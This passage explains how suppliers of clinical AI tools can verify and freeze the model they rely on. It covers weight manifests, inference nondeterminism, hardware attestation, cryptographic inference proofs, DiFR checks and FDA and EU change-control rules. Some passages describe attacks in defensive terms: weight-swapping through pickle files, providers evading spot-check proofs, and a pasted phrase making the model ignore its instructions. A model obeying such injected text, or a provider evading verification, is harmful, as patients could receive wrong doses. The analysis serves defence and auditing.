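The hospital's supplier can be surest which weights produced an answer if it runs the model itself. This is the nearest equivalent of static linking. If it can't get the weights, it can pay for a separate copy that the provider agrees not to change, or use a shared API whose provider supplies evidence of what it ran.

### Running published weights

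Some developers, such as DeepSeek, let anyone download their models' weights. A hospital that runs such a model on its own server decides when to replace it, but the download fixes only the weights. *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal by the independent researcher Song (2026) for verifying AI services, lists what else a provider would have to commit to before a customer could check a reply. These commitments include the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), the prompt templates, the number formats, the sampling rule and the rule for ending an answer.

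A supplier can record the same things in a manifest, a file that describes the whole configuration. For the dosing program it might look like this:

| Component | What the supplier records | What could otherwise change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of every weights file | The model itself |
| Tokenizer | A hash of its files | How "44lb" splits into tokens |
| Prompt template | The full text and its hash | The instruction to question unlikely weights |
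| Inference software | Versions and hashes, including compilers and drivers | The arithmetic, as in Claude's compiler fault |
| Numerical precision | The format of the weights and of stored intermediate results | Compression from 16 bits to 8 |
| Hardware | The chip model, and how many chips share the work | The order in which the chips add numbers |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, `top_p`, penalties and maximum length | Random variation, or answers that stop early |
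| Filters | Hashes and thresholds | Whether a note about an overdose gets through |
| Tools | Versions of the drug list and the output format | Which drug a name refers to |

The supplier can use this manifest as its baseline and hash it too, so the certificate needs to list only one value. The server can check the files at start-up, as a FIPS module checks its digest.

A hash works like that digest, so a match shows that the file is the one the supplier recorded, but not who made it.

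To create a digital signature, the developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. But a developer may sign many versions. If DeepSeek had signed both the April preview of V4 Pro and its August replacement, both would pass a signature check, and only the hash would show which one the supplier had tested.

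Neither check covers what happens once a program opens the file. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) mentions an attack, developed by the security firm's researchers, that swaps a model's weights while a program is loading them. The attack exploits pickle, a file format that can contain instructions as well as data. The supplier should choose a format that holds only numbers and restrict who can change the software that loads the weights.

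### Why identical files can give different answers

The same note can produce two different replies even when every hash matches and the temperature is zero. The AI company Thinking Machines explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

Computers usually store fractions to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits and drops the rest adds 6 to 1230, gets 1236 and stores 1230. Adding another 6 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two sixes first, it gets 12, and 1230 plus 12 is 1242, which it stores as 1240. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders on an ordinary computer and got 102 different totals.

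The order of addition changes with the batch size. In a large batch, each core can do whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add up the parts. On a shared API, the hospital's note might be in a batch of three at night and a batch of 60 at noon. A common explanation for the changing order was that a chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical, bit for bit.

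Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. The dosing program needs far fewer tokens than that for a weight and a drug name, which is mildly reassuring. But some prompts produce a near-tie at the first token, which the cheap change detectors for APIs exploit.

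To fix this, Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of each sum no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. The new versions lose some optimisations for small batches. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-editing models, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%, so a three-second reply would take about four seconds. SGLang's developers have adopted the same approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

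A hospital with its own server may not need the rewritten operations, because it could keep the batch size at one by processing one note at a time. It would also have to turn off the reuse of stored results from earlier prompts, which LMSYS names as another source of variation.

Repeatable answers make it much easier to analyse a change to the serving software, though they aren't necessarily better, since the model will now misread the same note every time. Suppose the supplier installs a security patch and reruns 30,000 representative notes. If no answer changes, then by the formula for error-free tests the rate of changed answers is below about one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. No nurse has to check these notes, because the supplier is only comparing the new answers with the old ones. Without the repair, the supplier couldn't tell whether a changed answer came from the patch or from the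 batch size.

The repair works only while the hardware and software stay the same. A new chip may add numbers in a different order, so the supplier would have to repeat the comparison.

### A dedicated copy under contract

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can download Claude or the GPT models sold through their APIs. But a provider can run a copy on machines reserved for one customer, and OpenAI offers dedicated capacity to some developers. The supplier could attach a manifest, with hashes computed by the provider, to the contract for this capacity and require the provider to get the supplier's consent before changing any entry. An auditor could inspect the files under an escrow arrangement like the FAA's.

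Reserved machines also have technical advantages. Each batch contains only the customer's own requests, and a router has fewer servers to which it could send a note by mistake. The customer still depends on the provider to keep the agreement and to notice its own faults.

In a dispute, most of the evidence will be the provider's own records. Signing them doesn't help much because, as Song points out, a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. The customer may have no record of its own. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts AI models, doesn't log requests unless the customer turns logging on.

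### Attestation in Apple's Private Cloud Compute

With attestation, the hardware signs a statement about which software it has loaded. Apple uses this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too complex for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process:

1. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacture, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys tied to the server's Secure Enclave, a built-in security processor.
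2. The server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it. Nobody can add to the list of approved code while the server is running.
3. Apple publishes measurements (in effect, hashes) of all this code in a public log, from which nobody can remove a release without detection.
4. The user's device checks the server's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the releases in the log.
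5. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. The load balancers that pass the request along can't.

The device makes this check before it sends any data. A dosing program could do the same and, if the check failed, ask the nurse to enter the patient's weight by hand.

Apple designed the system to protect privacy, though, and a device accepts any release in the log, including new ones Apple adds. A supplier wanting to keep one version fixed would need a program that accepted only the measurement named on its certificate. Replacing that version would then cause a visible failure, but the supplier would also need the provider to keep servers running the old release.

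The measurement must also cover the weights. Apple protects its model files with the same mechanism as its code, but its promise to publish concerns the software. In June 2024, Trail of Bits cited cryptographer Matthew Green's concern that it was unclear which machine-learning code Apple would release for audit. Apple has since opened a virtual research lab and published a detailed security guide, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after logging a release, so devices may be using a release that outsiders can't yet inspect.

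Users still have to trust Apple, which makes both the chips and the software. Some of the assurance about how it prepares the servers comes from a report in which Apple's own management asserts that its controls were effective in the year to July 2025 (Apple, 2025).

Song notes that customers of other services have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. According to noze, NVIDIA's paper on confidential computing with its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection.

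Attestation would be harder for Claude than for Apple's models. In a transcript published by Willison, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown says Claude now runs on AMD's chips as well as the three kinds it used in 2025. Song says the attestation available on certain GPUs doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic could offer an attested service on one kind of chip, but its customers would lose the flexibility of the others. In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a design in which servers receive secret keys only after their start-up software passes a check, but they called it "just a sketch".

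An attested server can also give wrong answers. If the approved software includes a faulty compiler, the hardware will correctly report that the server has loaded it.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A mathematical proof can remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider can then prove that those weights produced a given output from a given prompt. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

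Two systems described in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which the company developed with outside researchers. *Sable*, by the company MoonMath.ai and Solberg (2026), presents the other system and compares it with FlashProve. Most of the FlashProve figures here come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

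| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 per second |
| Time compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times as long, per GPU | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
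| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The computing time and storage look manageable for a hospital. At FlashProve's speed, a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds to prove on one H100, so a single chip could prove 2,000 such requests in a little over five hours. The hospital would have to store about 38 gigabytes of proofs a day. Few nurses would want to wait half a minute for each weight, so the hospital would probably check the proofs afterwards and learn of a substitution only after the pump had delivered the dose.

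The harder problem is that neither system proves the computation an ordinary AI server performs. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems replace the model's rounded fractions with whole numbers, which changes the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version does so at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Test performance may suffer less. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

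The supplier would therefore have to validate the whole-number version, and the provider would have to serve it. Test results for the original model wouldn't automatically carry over.

The systems also differ in how much of a reply they prove. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the most likely next token. A weight such as "20" might be a single token, but the dosing program also needs the drug's name. FlashProve can optionally check every token of a stored reply against a looser standard, but it doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that has been cut short still passes. Sable proves the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where it stops. But its proofs leak information about the model's weights, and roughly 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a closed model.

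FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the properties of their protocol. They also built a slow reference checker in Lean, and it agreed with the fast one on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so people still have to compare them.

Song tries to avoid the whole-number version with FlashProve-Next, which is separate from Anthropic's project. The provider runs its normal model and later proves randomly chosen parts of the computation, allowing for rounding. This can catch a provider that routes whole requests to a cheaper model. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Even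 a 10% limit is far too loose for a drug dose, since one wrong token can double it.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also uses spot checks. Its method cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof.

None of these proofs shows that an answer is correct, and they may omit part of the serving stack. Song's first version excludes separate classifiers, so Anthropic could have retrained its biology filter without affecting a proof of the main model's work. Song suggests that providers commit to each additional model separately.

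### Checking tokens with a shared seed

Someone allowed to hold the weights can check a service with much less computation by rerunning the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this despite small rounding differences.

Language models often use random numbers to choose tokens. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same random numbers. In a common method, the software scores each possible token, adds a random amount multiplied by the temperature to each score, and chooses the token with the highest total.

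Suppose the model gives "20" a score of 5.0 and "44" a score of 3.0. The temperature is 1, and the seed produces random amounts of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 5.3 and 4.1, so the verifier expects "20". If the provider returned "44", the gap is

(5.0 + 0.3) − (3.0 + 1.1) = 1.2

If the provider returned "20", the gap is zero, even if its scores differed from the verifier's by a few hundredths. Rounding can change the choice when two totals are nearly equal, but the gap is then small. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is larger than differences in hardware and software alone would produce.

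More than 98% of honest providers' tokens exactly matched the verifier's. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to four bits from the original. If the dosing program's replies are ten tokens long, 300 tokens is 30 replies. Subtler changes required more output to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the model's stored intermediate results were compressed to eight bits.

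Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a fault somewhat like Claude's compiler error. For 1% of tokens, the software ignored the model's scores and chose at random between the two most likely tokens. The basic method detected this in Llama 3.1 8B but missed it in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest servers used mixed hardware. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps solved the problem.

A variant called Activation-DiFR uses a compressed record of the model's internal activity, which the provider sends with the reply. It needed only two tokens to detect four-bit compression of the model. But a provider could write any text it liked, run the genuine model over it and produce a perfect record, because the record doesn't show whether the model wrote the text or only processed it.

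For an open model, the supplier can use DiFR today by sending prompts at temperature zero, which needs no shared seed. For Claude or GPT, the provider would have to give the weights, any hidden prompt and the seed to a trusted verifier, perhaps a testing laboratory. The provider could also run the check internally to find faults.

The methods differ in what the provider has to reveal and in whom the customer still has to trust:

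| Method | What the provider reveals | Whom or what the customer must trust | Does it identify the model behind one reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the weights oneself | The weights, to the customer | The developer who trained them, and the customer's own staff | Yes, from the customer's records |
| Dedicated copy | Whatever the contract requires, such as hashes | The provider | Only through the provider's records |
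| Attestation | Measurements, and the software to whoever inspects it | The chip maker and the inspectors | Yes, if the measurements cover the weights |
| FlashProve | A commitment and a proof for each request | The cryptography and the checking program | Yes, for the tokens it checks |
| DiFR | Weights, full prompt and seed, to the verifier | The verifier | No, it usually needs hundreds of tokens |

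### How a fixed model ages

All these methods can show that a model hasn't changed, but an unchanged model may gradually become less suitable. If the hospital opened a clinic where nurses write patients' weights in pounds, the error rate could rise even though every hash in the manifest still matched.

The supplier can watch for this by recording how often nurses correct the program. If corrections rise from 12 to 30 per 1,000 notes, fixed weights make the cause easier to find because the model can't have changed. The certificate should also list the kinds of notes the supplier tested, so that the supplier tests again when a new clinic starts using the program.

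If the model has to recognise a drug that came out after its training, it might replace the unfamiliar name with a similar one it knows. The supplier can keep the list of drugs outside the model and have the program check each name against it. When the name on the list doesn't appear word for word in the note, the program asks the nurse. Pharmacists can update the list, and an engineer can review each change. This works well for facts that fit in a table, but it won't teach the model to understand a new style of note-taking.

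Attackers may discover that a certain phrase, pasted into a note, makes the model ignore its instructions. The supplier can often respond without changing the model's weights, for example by filtering the phrase. Checking each child's body weight against the normal range for their age also limits the harm from attacks nobody has found yet, although it can't catch a wrong but plausible value. If these measures aren't enough, the supplier has to retrain or replace the model and repeat the tests. A hospital that runs its own model also has to find out about new attacks and respond to them, which an API provider might have done for all its customers at once.

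Support for the surrounding software and hardware will end too. A hospital can buy spare machines and isolate the server from the internet, which may be enough for several years. Eventually the hospital will need new chips, which may round numbers differently.

Whole-number models could make this move much easier, because every correct implementation must give exactly the same answer. Solberg found that such a model needn't be slow, since Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B wrote 27.5 tokens per second with one request at a time, compared with 21.0 for the usual 16-bit version. The hospital would have to accept some loss of accuracy, but it could measure that loss once, before certification.

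There is only a partial answer for the strongest models, whose developers don't release the weights. Reading a weight from a short note may not require such a model, so the supplier should first test open models on its own notes. If none is accurate enough, the supplier needs the provider's cooperation. Providers have some reason to cooperate. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that verifiable inference would also help them detect tampering by their own staff. But the published demonstrations of FlashProve and Sable so far use open models, and noze concludes that the proof available from production services is still the log.

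## Medical devices: approving a model's changes in advance

A customer who can't keep an old model forever needs an approval that stays valid when the model is replaced. Aviation allows this to a small extent, since an airline may alter some software within limits the regulator agreed beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further and can authorise a medical device together with a list of changes the manufacturer plans to make later, which may include retraining an AI model.

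### Software the manufacturer did not write

IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, for generally available software not written for the device and for older software without adequate development records. The FDA's nearest term is off-the-shelf software. Giese's *Off-the-Shelf Software Best Practices, FAQs, and Examples* quotes the agency's definition of it as a generally available component over which the manufacturer "cannot claim complete software life cycle control". The hospital's maths library fits both descriptions, and so does a model behind an API.

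A manufacturer may use such components without knowing how they were written, but it must know enough to control them. IEC 62304 sets out the main duties, some of which apply only if a failure could injure someone.

| What the manufacturer must do | For a maths library | For a model behind an API |
|---|---|---|
| Record the component's name, maker and exact version | Note the version number and a hash of the file | Note the snapshot name; an alias may not identify a version |
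| State what the component must do, and how well | Round halves up | Read weights with an error rate below a stated limit |
| State what it needs in order to run | Name the processor and operating system | Rely on the provider, which chooses both |
| Review its published faults for possible dangers | Read the project's bug list | Read the provider's incident reports, if there are any |
| Plan for upgrades and the end of support | Keep the old file until the new one passes its tests | Work to the provider's retirement date |

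The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) addresses many of the same issues. The guidance dates from 1999, when a typical component was a commercial operating system. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will keep wrong versions out of the device. For riskier devices, it asks for assurance about the developer's methods, preferably from an audit, and for a way to maintain the component if the developer stops supporting it. A small device company has little chance of auditing a large AI provider, and it can't maintain a model whose weights it has never had.

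### When a change needs a new submission

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. Higher-risk devices need premarket approval, and new kinds of device with no predicate can use the De Novo route.

Under the rules set out in FDA (2025), the clearance letter for an insulin app called UpDoc, the manufacturer of a cleared device must submit another 510(k) for a major change in the device's intended use, or for any change that "could significantly affect" its safety or effectiveness. The word "could" means the manufacturer has to judge the risk before it has seen any harm. The manufacturer must review, approve and document even those changes that need no submission.

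Separate FDA guidance on software changes generally exempts a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, as long as it has no other effect on the device. A manufacturer can therefore often install a security patch without the device losing its clearance, whereas a cryptographic module with the same patch would lose its validation until a laboratory had tested it.

A new language model is harder to exempt because retraining can have unintended effects on its behaviour, as the GPT-4o update showed. A manufacturer would therefore struggle to argue from a release note that the change couldn't affect safety.

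### What a change control plan contains

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA has authorised. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans emerged as early as 2020, before Congress added the section.

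The FDA issued its final guidance on change control plans for AI software in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It applies to all three routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan has three parts.

The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, such as retraining a model on more data of the same type or accepting the same signal from a new sensor. The manufacturer also says whether it will make each change by hand or automatically, and whether every device will get the same change.

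The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check the changes. It covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and their pass marks, and the release of the update, including what the manufacturer will tell users about it. If a modified version fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It must also cover how the changes interact, because two changes that are harmless separately might be dangerous together. OpenAI had a similar problem when training changes that each looked promising combined to weaken its main reward signal.

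A plan cannot cover a change of intended use. The maker of a heart monitor could use a plan to retrain its software to give fewer false alarms, but not to start selling the monitor as a predictor of heart attacks. Altering the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. To guard against gradual drift, the law requires any company using the device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the manufacturer later changed under the plan.

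In its letter to UpDoc, the FDA warns that if a deviation from the plan amounts to a significant change and the company doesn't submit a new 510(k), the device becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms that mean the company may not sell it.

### UpDoc's plan

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor sets the treatment plan, the patient reports blood sugar readings by typing or talking to the app, and the software works out the next dose under the doctor's rules. The FDA cleared the app and its change control plan on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions six categories of change but lists only five, and the company's summary also lists five.

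| Category | An example | The limit on it |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings and clinical definitions | A different target range for fasting blood sugar | The clinical decision logic stays the same |
| Insulin products | A newly approved insulin | UpDoc adds it to the list with its dosing tables |
| Dosing features | Counting carbohydrates before a meal | The feature stays within the cleared dosing logic |
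| Interface | Instructions in Spanish or Mandarin | Safety-critical steps stay the same |
| Ways of entering data | Readings from Apple HealthKit | The type and quality of the data stay the same |

UpDoc must pass all its automated tests before any of these changes is released. Imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly, and the permitted rate of wrong unit conversions is zero. These requirements are sensible for ordinary code, where an engineer can read the conversion formula, but they are harder to interpret for a language model, because passing every test only puts an upper limit on its error rate.

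None of the five categories covers replacing a language model. A new model behind the existing voice interface would arguably count as a change to how patients enter data, but that category's examples are all new channels or input modes, and the public summaries don't mention a model. UpDoc would have to put such a replacement through its ordinary change control and decide whether the replacement needed a new 510(k).

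UpDoc's product may well include a language model that the company could replace. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports UpDoc's June 2026 announcement that the product used "patient-facing large language models". According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

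Yet in September 2026 a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised over 1,500 devices with an AI component but no "generative AI-enabled device". Perhaps the FDA doesn't count a device as generative if the model only collects information, but it hasn't said so publicly. On the evidence available in late 2026, one maker said its cleared device used a large language model, but the FDA had not acknowledged any such device. A few other generative tools had the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which gives a developer more help from the agency but is not an authorisation.

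UpDoc's design limits what a bad model could do. Suppose a patient says "one-fifteen" and a new model transcribes it as 150. If the target range is 80 to 130, the algorithm would treat an in-range reading as high and might raise the insulin dose. By default, one adjustment can't exceed 20%, which limits the harm from a single mistake. But three wrong increases of 20% in a row would raise the dose by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728), unless it reached the doctor's maximum first. The FDA could clear the fixed algorithm with some confidence, but a change of model could still affect how often the algorithm receives a wrong number.

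Some plans cover changes to an AI model that the manufacturer controls. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review* describes SleepStageML, software from Beacon Biosignals that identifies sleep stages from brain recordings. The software's plan, cleared in December 2023, lets Beacon modify the machine-learning model and the steps before and after it.

### A note summariser whose provider replaces the model

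Suppose a company sells a program that sends an emergency patient's old notes to an outside model, which condenses them into one page with allergies at the top. Doctors rely on the page when they have no time to read the full record, so if it omits a penicillin allergy, someone could die. Suppose also that the FDA regulates the program as a device, although Covington points out that the agency hasn't made clear which generative AI functions count as devices.

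The company knows that the provider will retire the model one day and wants a PCCP to cover the replacement.

| Part of the plan | What the company could write | What it can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Switch to a later model from the same provider; keep the same use, input and page layout | What the later model will be |
| Modification protocol | Test it on old records with known allergies; release it only if it omits few enough | What data the provider will train it on |
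| Impact assessment | The main danger is a missed allergy; the hospital pharmacy's own allergy check reduces it | What new kinds of error it will make |

The company can specify in advance how well the replacement must perform, but it can't describe the change. The FDA asks for the plan to describe specific modifications, and a reviewer could reasonably find "a later model" too vague. The company could solve this by naming a successor already on sale, but the plan would be out of date if the provider changed its recommended replacement, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

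Testing is possible if the old and new models are available at the same time. The company has to choose a pass mark before it sees the results, and the choice is harder than it looks. Suppose the current model omits an allergy from 0.4% of pages, or about eight in 2,000. A limit of ten sounds strict but fair. By chance alone, though, a replacement that was exactly as good would exceed the limit about 18% of the time, and one that omitted twice as many allergies would pass about 8% of the time. With more records, the company can reduce both risks:

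| Records tested | Most omissions allowed | Chance that an equally good model fails | Chance that a model with twice the omissions passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 18% | 8% |
| 8,000 | 44 | 2% | 0.5% |

Whether the company can delay the change depends on what it bought. If it uses a snapshot, it can wait until the retirement date. Suppose the provider announces on 1 March that it will retire the model on 30 April, giving 60 days' notice. The company runs its 8,000 records through the replacement, which omits 61 allergies, many of them written as abbreviations. The engineers add a list of abbreviations to the prompt and test again on fresh records. If the replacement passes and the plan allows changes to the prompt, the company can switch in April without a new submission.

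If it fails again, the company still loses the old model on 30 April. A change control plan relies on the manufacturer being able to keep the old model, because a device that does so is still the device the FDA reviewed. Even if the company had sent the FDA a new 510(k) on 1 March and the agency had reviewed it as quickly as UpDoc's, the answer would have come on 25 May. The company would have to switch off the summaries for at least 25 days and give doctors the full notes. A good plan for an outside model should therefore include a tested way of withdrawing the function.

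The company can reverse the change only while the old model is still available. If doctors report missed allergies on 20 April, it has ten days left to switch back, but if the reports arrive on 2 May, it is too late.

| | Alias | Snapshot | Weights the company holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the change in advance? | Only the required performance | Only the required performance, until the provider names a successor | Yes |
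| Test before release? | Only if the provider first offers the new version under another name | Yes, while both models are available | Yes |
| Delay it? | No | Until the retirement date | Yes |
| Reverse it? | Only if the old version is still available under another name | Until the retirement date | Yes |

With an alias, the device could breach its plan overnight, because the new model might start summarising notes before the company had tested it. The FDA's warning to UpDoc is about deviations from the plan and makes no exception for those a supplier causes. An alias is therefore a poor choice for a device with a change control plan.

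### What the FDA has said about outside models

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI in November 2024. It wanted manufacturers to report how repeatable a device's answers are, how often it hallucinates (states false information as fact) and how severe its errors are. According to the FDA's account of the meeting, the committee accepted that manufacturers might struggle to supply this information for a device built on someone else's foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies adapt. It thought details of the model's training data might then be important.

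In August 2026 the FDA returned to the subject with a discussion paper. Its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is not draft guidance and doesn't consider whether the agency would need new legal powers. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. Covington thinks formal policy could still be months or years away.

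Under the FDA's discussion paper, the manufacturer would be responsible for the finished device, whoever made the model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the paper as saying that evaluation would cover the device as people will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". A test of the note summariser would include its prompt, filters and page layout. One of the paper's ten proposed areas for testing includes weight-based dosing, unit conversions and implausible values, which are the hospital dosing program's main weaknesses.

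The agency also recognises that the manufacturer may not initiate the change. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that an outside model may influence refusals, content policies, output formatting and version control, among other things, while the manufacturer has limited access to information about the model. Question 24 of the 26 in the FDA's paper covers updates that the manufacturer does not initiate. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering controls that range from the manufacturer's internal records to authorisation before a change takes effect, with PCCPs as one mechanism. Prior authorisation would work only if somebody could hold back the new model until the FDA had decided.

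Car regulators already rely heavily on the manufacturer's own process. Under UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, an authority assesses how a manufacturer prepares, checks and delivers software updates, and certifies that process for up to three years. The manufacturer then decides whether each update affects the vehicle's type approval, the permission to sell that type of car. If it does, the manufacturer applies to extend the approval or obtain a new one, and changes the RXSWIN, an identification number for the software relevant to the approval. Inspectors can read this number from the car, and the manufacturer records which software versions it covers. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to its previous software version or to a safe state. All this depends on the manufacturer knowing about each update. If a car used a model behind an API, its RXSWIN could stay the same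 after the provider had replaced the model.

### Master files, monitoring and contracts

The FDA has no equivalent authority over model providers. According to Innolitics, the discussion paper says that the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such". The paper therefore suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", in which a provider would give the FDA confidential information about its model. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA what is in the capsule without telling the drug company. It also resembles the FAA's escrow arrangement for operating systems. The file could describe the model's training data, its known failures in healthcare and the provider's promises to give notice of updates. It wouldn't authorise the model for any use.

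This could fill the largest gap in the note summariser's plan, because a provider could describe to the FDA how it trained the new model. But the paper acknowledges that providers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a provider that sells mostly to programmers and office workers may see little reason to file. The provider would also need to update the file with each new model.

The FDA also suggests accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch measures one version of the model, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also welcomed the attention to monitoring, but told MedTech Dive that current standards for it are looser than they should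 be.

Monitoring is essential for a device whose model can change, but it is slow to find rare errors. Suppose the note summariser produces 200 pages a day and clinicians check 50 of them. If the share of pages that omit an allergy doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%, the clinicians should find about 12 omissions in a month instead of six. If the company investigates whenever they find more than ten, it has about a 65% chance of noticing the doubling by the end of the month. By then, the new model would have left an allergy off about 24 more pages than the old one. A test before the switch could have prevented these omissions, so monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when the company can test first.

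In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether a manufacturer could repeat a performance test every night to catch a cloud provider changing a model unexpectedly. The test would usually reveal a large change within a day, and it needs no clinicians once the company has an answer key. It wouldn't stop the new model from being used on patients in the meantime.

A contract can give the manufacturer time to test a new model before the old one is replaced. The discussion paper asks which contractual arrangements and technical controls manufacturers could use to detect and respond to updates, and Innolitics advises them to negotiate fixed versions and change notices now. If the note summariser's maker needs 30 days for testing and might then need a new 510(k), it should ask for at least 115 days' notice, which allows for a review as long as UpDoc's 85 days. It also needs access to both models throughout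 the notice period, notice of changes to filters and system prompts, and a period after the switch in which it can still return to the old model. A large manufacturer may be able to get these terms, but a start-up that can't would be safer building its device on a model whose weights it can download, if one passes its tests.

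## The EU AI Act: when a changed model needs a new assessment

Unlike the FDA, the European Union has power over the companies that supply AI models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on them and on the companies that build products with their models. The Act calls both "providers". Here, "vendor" means the company that sells the finished product, and "model supplier" means the company whose model the product calls.

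Suppose a vendor sells retailers a tool that ranks job applications. The tool sends each CV to a general-purpose model to assess how well the applicant fits the job. The vendor's code refers to the model by an alias. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) considers a similar tool and concludes that its builder becomes the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, even if the underlying general-purpose system is not high-risk.

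Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the vendor must show in a conformity assessment that it meets requirements in areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, vendors of recruitment software carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside body. The certificate is in effect the vendor's own declaration, and nobody outside the company has to ask before launch why the code refers to the model by an alias.

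### The timetable

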